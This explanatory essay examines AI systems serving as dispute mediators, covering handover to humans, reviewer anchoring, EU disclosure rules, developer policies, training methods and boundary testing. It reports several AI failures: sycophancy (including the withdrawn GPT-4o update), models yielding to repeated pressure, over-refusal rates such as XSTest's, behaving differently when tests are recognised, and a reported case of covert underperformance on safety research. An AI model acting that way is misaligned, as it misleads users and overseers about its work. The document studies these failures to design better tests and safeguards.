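If an error is four times as bad as asking, a model should hand over when its expected accuracy is below 75 percent. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for the kind of case it was given, and estimated the accuracy at which the model handed over half the time. That point was 53 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B handed over so often that its estimated point was above 100 percent.

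None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had not yet been told the costs. But a service that replaced one model with the other could unintentionally change how often couples see a human. Telling the models the costs helped, especially when they could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 87.1 percent of cases with both, compared with 64.7 percent with neither. Without the hint from the statistical rule, the models were also overconfident about their own accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and type of case.

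In a real mediation, the AI would also have to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several pieces of necessary information in each of a set of programming and database tasks. The models could ask a simulated person for this information. With complete information, four leading models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5 to 39 percent, and they did even worse on the programming tasks.

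The test is strict, since a model fails a task if it misses a single gap, and all four models now have successors, but how they failed is still informative. OpenAI's models rarely asked questions and filled the gaps with guesses, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more irrelevant questions in the database tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in those tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent from the task description alone. An AI mediator is likewise unlikely to learn everything it needs from an intake form, so it should reconsider whether to hand over as the talks go on.

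Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested handing over more directly. They wrote 400 short healthcare scenarios in which a model had to answer, ask a question, decline or call in a human. Five small open models missed between 32 and 97 percent of the cases that called for a human, although their instructions warned that a missed case was worse than an unnecessary call. The best of them made an acceptable choice in 97 percent of the straightforward scenarios, so a demonstration on easy cases would have hidden the problem. Often a model named the danger in its reasons and then just asked another question. (One author set the correct answers, without clinicians, and much larger models may do better.)

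The models' stated confidence was little use as a warning, because it averaged between 83 and 95 percent and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Simple rules that looked for contradictions, missing facts and danger words worked better, cutting missed cases to between 12 and 24 percent. But when the researchers reworded the danger signs to avoid the listed phrases, the rules caught none of them. Ruth might say "he gets like that when he's tired", which is unlikely to be on any list of danger words.

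### What human reviewers catch

The screening example assumed that a person misses 15 percent of coerced cases, but that figure may not hold if the person sees the AI's opinion first. Suppose the AI's note reads "no sign of coercion" and the reassured screener misses 35 percent. The threshold for handing over then rises from 4 to 20 percent, because the person is now hardly better than the AI.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can strongly influence the people reviewing them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3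 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. An AI that is wrong less often would cause fewer such errors, but reviewers might become less watchful.

Reviewers can miss even an obvious error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in another, and teachers could work it out from a list showing which answers were correct. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if it supposedly came from an AI. The paper reports that this gap was 22 percent larger for the AI after statistical adjustment, although the raw averages differ by about 14 percent. The supposed source made no clear difference when the mark was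 too generous.

The AI label therefore explains only a small part of the problem. The proposed mark was three points too low, and nearly half of that error remained even when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague. A draft ruling may anchor a judge in the same way, whoever wrote it.

People are also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nevada's plan for benefits rulings has this flaw, because referees who disagree with the AI have more work to do. Paying people for correct answers doesn't fully solve the problem. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions with help from an AI that was set up to give some wrong answers. Faulty advice still lowered their accuracy when they received incentives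 and feedback on each question, and using the AI made them more confident even after errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a similar mistake in an American court case. A lawyer filed precedents without noticing they were invented, and the trial judge, who also missed this, relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of an AI's responses, a figure that excludes any they failed to notice. Cardiologists who worked with the AI usually caught the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for court cases in which the defendant never responds. It pointed reviewers to the evidence for each legal requirement, raised their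 accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. Pointing to a line in a document probably helps because reviewers can check it in seconds.

Explanations are less reliable. *From model failure to system harm* cites a trial with 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations gave no significant protection. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. People also rely on an AI less if they have to decide before they see its advice.

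People who decide before seeing an AI's advice may ignore it even when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before an AI advised them. Members of the general public switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 9.0 percent of responses, and US military cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than that. In abuse screening, a service can reduce this problem by requiring screeners to explain in writing why they are dismissing an AI's warning.

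### Designing the handover

Some events should trigger a handover without any calculation, including a party's request for a person, a report of fear, and a request that the AI decide the dispute. The AI should then hand over immediately; models in the healthcare test often delayed by asking another question. For everything else, the AI can use the deferral rule, with simple checks for contradictions or missing facts as a backup.

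The AI should hand the case to a named person who can act on it. *From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that useful oversight requires knowledge, enough time to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A mediator with forty open cases and no power to stop a session lacks most of these. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), there is no general standard for how AI agents should recruit people and check their work. Each service therefore has to write its own procedure, which should cover who is on duty and what the AI does if that person doesn't answer.

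Confidentiality limits what the AI can pass on, because a new mediator is a new listener. The AI should ask each party at the start what it may share with a human successor. For Ruth and Sam, the arrangement could look like this:

| Information | Does the human mediator get it? | Does the other party get it? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the sale date but not on weekdays | Yes | Both already know |
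| Sam would wait two years for two weeknights | Only if Sam agreed to share it | Only if Sam agrees |
| Ruth says she is afraid of Sam | Yes, if the AI told her so before it asked | No |
| The AI's own view of the case | After reading the parties' messages | No |

The mediator should read the messages before the AI's view, to avoid being anchored by it. But a warning about immediate danger should come first, because a delay could do more harm than anchoring.

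Both parties need to know that the AI is stopping, who will take over and when, and what that person will see. They don't both need to know why, though Sam may guess the reason if the AI calls in a human only after someone reports abuse. The service could avoid this by having a person speak privately with each partner at a fixed stage in every case. That costs more, but the low threshold in the screening example already suggested human screening for nearly everyone.

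The AI also has to stop its unfinished work. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had prepared a corrected version of an AI's draft, with the fabricated authorities removed. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. If Ruth's AI has an offer waiting to go out when a person takes over, it should hold the offer until that person approves it.

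### Disclosure and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *You Talkin' to Me?* that the amendment postponing some of the Act's other duties left this one largely untouched. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

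The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the duty. People must learn no later than the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms of use or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough. An agent that negotiates or concludes contracts should also disclose whom it acts for, so Ruth's agent would have to name her to Sam. The AI may need to repeat the notice where people could easily be misled or are in distress, for example in legal assistance or complaints handling.

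A company still has the duty even if a human could step in. The duty doesn't cover AI-written messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main contact. So after a handover, this rule wouldn't require Ruth's mediator to tell her that an AI had drafted such a message. The mediator should tell her anyway, because reviewers often miss errors.

The Commission says the duty is partly meant to prevent people from relying on AI too much. The experiment with the Greek teachers gives some reason to doubt that a label does this, since the teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". This is her judgement, since the experiment tested a label, not a warning. But in Shaw and Nave's study, people followed faulty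 advice even when they received feedback on each answer, which is stronger than a general warning.

The parties still need the label to consent, but a more specific notice seems more likely to change how much they rely on the AI. Ruth can act on "I can't tell whether someone is standing next to you", but not on "AI can make mistakes". The EU duty requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, so it would not oblige a company to add the more specific notice.

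## Training and testing a model to keep to its role

A mediation service can promise Ruth a specific warning and a human mediator on request, but it relies on a language model to give the warning and hand her over. Most services rent the model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which has already trained it to follow the developer's rules.

### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic comes closest to setting a role boundary in its *Usage Policy*, which binds its customers. The version in force since 12 November 2026 sets conditions for anyone who uses Claude for "deciding or recommending the outcome of a civil, administrative, or arbitral matter". A qualified person with the authority to change the result must review it before anyone acts on it, and remains responsible for it. The customer must also tell the people affected that AI was involved. The same conditions apply to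 advising someone on a specific legal matter and to preparing legal documents for them to sign. In criminal cases, customers may not use Claude even to suggest a decision such as a sentence, though a court may use it for legal research.

The policy does not mention mediation or negotiation. A service that mediates between Ruth and Sam therefore has to work out which rule covers each thing its AI does:

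| What the AI does | Does a qualified person have to review it? |
|---|---|
| Explains how courts usually divide a house | No, this is general information |
| Tells Ruth what a court would probably give her | Yes, this is advice on her own legal position |
| Suggests trading a later sale for two weeknights | Unclear |
| Divides the furniture by a formula both of them chose | No, the AI exercises no judgment about them |
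| Drafts the settlement for them to sign | Yes |

Much of an evaluative AI mediator's work is suggesting trades. In a separation, such a suggestion might count as advice on a legal matter, and then an AI could hardly run a live session without a qualified person reading along. These conditions may not apply at all to disputes between companies. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which explained an earlier version of the policy, limited them to outputs that reach consumers, and the current policy exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual.

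Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks the policy, but only once it notices. Until then, Claude's behaviour depends on its training, for which Anthropic uses a different document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for the model. Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. So Sam could expect Ruth's agent to tell the truth but not to take Sam's side. As Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the constitution relies more on principles than on fixed rules, though it has a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A service that wants a precise boundary for its mediator should therefore write one itself.

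OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. By default the model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and it may take a side when asked. Permission to take sides suits a private adviser, but a mediation service would have to switch it off because either party could ask the model to take a side.

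Two other passages fit these roles better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes one in which OpenAI tells GPT to help users think through a decision, but not to treat its prediction of what they will choose as their actual choice. So even if the AI is almost certain that Ruth would accept a later sale, it can't treat her as having accepted it. In the other, OpenAI forbids GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating, so a mediator that must not decide can't ask another AI for a verdict and pass it on.

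OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in law and other sensitive areas without human review. They also barred tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

### When two users disagree

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from the company that built the application, then those from its users. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Mowshowitz found this chain of command essentially unchanged in the 2026 version.

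That works for one person who changes their mind, but it could go wrong with two people in a dispute. Suppose the software presents Ruth and Sam to the AI as users of equal rank. Ruth writes that the AI must not pick a date for the sale, and Sam later writes that it should. If the AI applies the rule literally, it will follow Sam's instruction because he wrote last. A service can prevent this by putting the boundary in its own instructions, which take priority over both users' instructions.

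### Writing the rule

The boundary for a mediator might be "may mediate, must not decide". A model needs more than these five words, because it isn't obvious what counts as deciding. A usable version could read:

> You may ask questions, summarise, and propose options that either party can reject. Do not choose between the parties on a disputed point or fill in a term they have left open, even if both ask you to. If they ask, tell them that you won't decide, continue with what you can do, and offer to hand the question to the mediator on duty.

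The rule should come with its reasons. Ruth and Sam agreed to mediation, so they have not agreed to be bound by the AI's decision. Sam may also have told the AI in confidence that he would wait two years for his share of the house, which he would be unlikely to tell someone who could make him wait. These reasons help with cases the rule doesn't mention. If the couple ask the AI to toss a coin for the piano, it can, because they chose the method and the AI makes no judgment. It should refuse to name a price for the piano if they have promised to accept whatever it says.

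Examples help too, if they are difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An example in which Sam shouts "You be the judge!" would have the same flaw. A more useful example would show him asking the AI to tidy up the draft agreement, which still has a blank for the weekday.

### From the rule to a trained model

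The developer then needs conversations in which the rule matters. Language models can write these by playing Ruth, Sam and the mediator, varying the dispute, the language and the level of anger. Helping should be the right response in about half of them, because a model trained only on improper requests may learn to refuse whenever a couple mentions a date.

Several methods can turn these conversations into training.

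**Critique and revision.** *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced this method. Suppose the model first tells the couple that they should sell in July. The developer has the model criticise this answer in light of the rule, and the model points out that the couple disagree about July. The model then writes a new answer that compares July with next summer and asks what each of them would need to accept either. The developer trains the model on the new answer.

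In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the rule better. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores guide further training. Azar reports that Anthropic uses the current constitution both to generate training text and to rank responses. The method's weakness is that the critic may miss the same mistakes as the model it criticises. If it doesn't recognise "most couples in your position would sell in July" as a decision, the trained model will probably keep writing such sentences.

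**Reasoning from the rule.** *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes how to train a model to reason about a rule before answering. The model first answers prompts that include the rule and reasons about how it applies. A second model, also given the rule, keeps only the good answers. The developer then removes the rule from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rule by itself. Further training rewards answers that follow the rule. OpenAI reported that the method made its models harder to trick and less likely to refuse requests they should have helped with.

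Training a model to reason about its rules suits a role boundary, because the same answer can be proper or improper depending on what the couple have agreed to do with it. But a model can reason its way out of a rule, for example by concluding that a couple this exhausted would be better off if it gave them a date.

**Rewarding partial help.** If training only punishes violations, the safest answer is always a flat refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety rules and penalised serious violations more than slight ones. Models trained this way were more helpful than models taught either to comply or to refuse, and their remaining failures were less severe.

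One simple way to combine the two aims is to multiply a mark for helpfulness by a mark for keeping to the rule. With invented marks, four replies to "just pick a date" might score as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Keeps to the rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell in July | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| I can't help with that | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A comparison of both dates and a question for each party | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
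| I can't decide, but most couples would choose July | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The comparison rightly scores higher than the flat refusal, but the hint about most couples gets the highest reward because the marker treated it as a slight violation. Training on these marks would teach the model to decline to decide and then give a verdict in the same sentence. OpenAI developed its method for questions where the danger depends on how much detail the answer gives, such as how to ignite a firework, so leaving out some of the detail makes the answer safer. But Ruth and Sam can act on a one-word verdict, so a marker should give a hint zero, the same as an open verdict.

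### Instructions and product limits

A service usually can't retrain a developer's model, but it can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Writing one takes an afternoon, and the service can change it when the law changes or a new mediator comes on duty. However, the model may misread the prompt or lose track of it in a long session. Training makes the behaviour more dependable across sessions, but only the developer can correct a mistake in it, and the mistake affects every service that uses the model.

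Neither of these makes a violation impossible, but a product limit can prevent some violations. The software could refuse to issue an award until an arbitrator has signed it, or to mark an issue as settled until both Ruth and Sam have confirmed it from their own accounts. Even if Sam talked the AI into announcing that the house was his, the issue would stay open until Ruth confirmed it. Anthropic's usage policy requires something similar for machines that Claude controls. The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, has to enforce limits on speed and force. Anthropic requires human review for legal decisions, but it doesn't require the software to enforce that review.

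Product limits also have gaps. Software that blocks a signature can't stop Ruth from reading the AI's opinion and giving in. A programming error can disable a limit too, as when the American Arbitration Association's software let arbitrators skip feedback it was meant to require. To keep the AI to its role, a service would use product limits for actions that take effect, such as signing, and rely on training and instructions for what the AI writes.

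### Testing the boundary

A good test shows whether a model can tell the roles apart, so it should use pairs of requests that are alike except for the role:

| The mediator should do this | The mediator should decline this |
|---|---|
| Suggest two sale dates to discuss | Choose the sale date |
| Set out each side's best argument about Wednesdays | Say who is right about Wednesdays |
| Write up the terms the couple agreed | Fill in the weekday they left open |
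| Suggest a figure that either can reject | Suggest a figure that both have promised to accept |

A model that helps with both requests in a pair has probably missed the boundary, while one that declines both may be reacting to the topic.

Graders, whether people or programs, must judge the model by what it did rather than what it said about itself. In earlier tests, some models named a danger and then carried on. One called a boyfriend's demand manipulative but still drafted the letter giving in to it. Likewise, an answer that begins "I can't decide this for you" but ends by choosing a date counts as a decision. A second model can do most of the grading, but people who know mediation should check a sample, particularly answers that only hint at a decision.

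A single request is too easy a test, because real parties don't give up after one refusal. In a longer test, a simulated Sam asks repeatedly, first politely, then by claiming that Ruth has agreed, that the court date is tomorrow, or that a human mediator would have decided by now. The tester records whether and when the model gives in.

Swapping the parties' names tests for favouritism. The tester takes a finished dialogue about money, gets the model's proposal, swaps the names Ruth and Sam throughout, and runs it again. Suppose the person who wants to keep the house gets 54 percent under the name Ruth and 50 percent under the name Sam. Only the names have changed, so the four-point difference comes from them or from chance. To tell which, the tester needs many dialogues and several runs of each. The same method works for writing style and for who speaks first.

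Here is a small test set with invented scores for two models:

| Part of the test | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proper requests | Over-refusals | 4% | 22% |
| 100 requests to decide | Missed refusals | 20% | 2% |
| 50 dialogues with 15 pushes each | Gave in | 62% | 24% |
| 100 dialogues with names swapped | Average change in a party's share | 1 point | 5 points |

Model A decides too often and Model B refuses too often, but accuracy alone doesn't show this difference because both models handled 88 percent of the 200 single requests correctly.

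The cost of each mistake depends on how often people ask the AI to decide. Suppose 500 out of every 10,000 real requests do so. Model A would give 100 improper verdicts and turn away 380 proper requests. Model B would give only 10 verdicts, but it would turn away 2,090 proper requests. Choosing Model B would therefore prevent 90 verdicts at the price of 1,710 extra refusals, or 19 refusals for each verdict. That may be worth it for childcare, with a human mediator on duty to take the refused requests. For a dispute over a jersey it probably isn't. (The deferral rule can weigh these costs, if the service can estimate them.)

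Model B's 24 percent in long dialogues may look surprising next to its 2 percent on single requests. But if it has a 2 percent chance of giving in at each push, and the pushes are independent, its chance of giving in at least once in 15 is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

So persistence can work even if the model's failure rate doesn't rise over a long conversation. A low failure rate per message is not enough to protect against a party who can send as many messages as he likes.

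Small tests can also give false reassurance. If a model makes no mistakes in 100 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 requests without a mistake. The model might also recognise the test and be more careful than usual. In the new Model Spec, OpenAI tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, but admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A service should also check a sample of its real sessions, with the parties' permission.

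### Over-refusal and role drift

Published tests of over-refusal mostly use harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, including how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of them. Developers have greatly reduced this error since then, but it could easily recur in family disputes, where people talk about fighting for the children and killing the deal. A model might refuse to mediate because of such words, yet fail to notice when someone asks it to decide the dispute in language that isn't alarming.

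The rates can also differ by language. Several models were much more likely to write the letter giving in to the controlling boyfriend in Chinese than in English. A service that tests only in English could give Chinese-speaking couples a mediator that refuses such requests much less often.

Role drift is a gradual departure from the assigned role as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of chatbots different system prompts and let them talk to each other. The chatbots drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, partly, the researchers found, because the models gave the opening instructions less and less weight as the dialogue grew. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a related problem. When the researchers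 revealed a task piece by piece instead of all at once, the average performance of 15 models fell by 39 percent.

Current models can work for hours on long tasks, so these figures are probably too pessimistic now. They are still a reason to test at the length of a real mediation, which can easily run to a hundred messages. A service can also have a second model check each message before it goes out. If that model sees the rule and the draft message but not Sam's fifteen appeals, he can't wear it down. (It would need to know what the couple have promised to do with the answer, or it would miss the figure that both have agreed to accept.)

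### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, found that Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The study describes these two subjects as exceptions to a lower overall rate. The rate for relationships is a concern for a model that might advise Ruth.

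*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a kind of swap test, giving models each side's account of the same moral conflicts. In 48 percent of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong. A test that only swaps names in a joint session would miss this, because the flattery occurs when one party talks to the model alone. A mediator that meets Ruth and Sam separately could tell each of them that they are right, so the test has to include private sessions and compare what the model told each party.

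Flattery can do harm in a dispute even if the advice is otherwise sound. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

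That preference makes user ratings a dangerous training signal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI later explained that it rewards a model for good responses during training, and that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check (Willison, 2025). A mediation service would be tempted to train on ratings too, since it will naturally ask Ruth and Sam to rate their mediator. It can use the ratings to find complaints, but it should not train on them.

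### Why the model should refuse openly

A model that objects to a task might also do it badly without telling anyone. OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If an AI mediator did this and the talks failed, Ruth and Sam would probably blame each other.

Covert refusal also makes the tests unreliable, because a marker would count a vague, lazy summary as help and the model would appear to have no over-refusals. The tester can check for this by giving the model the same papers twice, once as a mediator's file and once as, say, a history exercise, and comparing the quality of the summaries. Training should penalise a poor summary that the model presents as its best work more heavily than an honest refusal. Claude's constitution takes the same position.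 Claude may decline all or part of a task, but should not hand over a deliberately weakened result while pretending otherwise.

### Who should set the boundary

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI divides responsibility. The company sets the outer limits and trains the model to respect them, other developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work. This leaves little room for the model's own view of what is good for society. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue by themselves. This is mostly reassuring in mediation, since Ruth and Sam should not have to wonder whether the AI will abandon its role because it has formed an opinion about their marriage. But a model that keeps strictly to its role may let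 a frightened spouse sign away the house, unless its instructions include an exception for such cases.

Developers are in a good position to train a model to keep to a role, but not to choose that role for everyone. If Anthropic or OpenAI trained its models never to propose a verdict, arbitration services couldn't use them to draft awards, even when both parties had agreed to this and a person would sign the award. Developers would do better to train a model to recognise which role it has and notice when someone tries to change it. In the training conversations, the model should act as an arbitrator's assistant and a private adviser as well as a mediator.

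The public also has little say in a developer's rules. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises Anthropic for assuming that people won't want to know the details of a document that affects them, and thinks the company should have written a more accessible version. Sam can hardly object to a rule about his mediator if he can't find or understand it. A short public page on what the model will and won't do in a dispute would help him more than a long statement of values.

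The company that runs the service knows more about the dispute, including whether a human mediator is on duty, but it also has its own interests. In 2025, OpenAI justified giving such companies broad freedom partly by trusting that those with overly restrictive rules would lose customers. Competition may restrain a shop's chatbot, but it works less well when Ruth's employer chooses and pays for the AI that mediates her complaint, because she can't take her complaint to a competitor. A boundary that protects her from her employer therefore has to come from the developer or the law.

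Legislators have the best claim to set limits that nobody in the dispute can waive, such as the French requirement for a human arbitrator, because they answer to the public in a way that developers don't. But laws change slowly and apply only within their own jurisdictions, while the same model serves couples in Lyon and Boston. The service has to tell the model which law applies, since the model may infer the wrong one from the language the parties write in.

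Within the law, Ruth and Sam should have more power to narrow the AI's role than to widen it. Either of them alone should be able to stop the AI from making proposals, or to ask for a human. If they want it to pick a date for the sale, both must agree, and a message from Sam saying that Ruth is fine with it would not be enough. The service should ask each of them in private, in case one is pressuring the other. The AI would then take on a new role under new instructions from the service.
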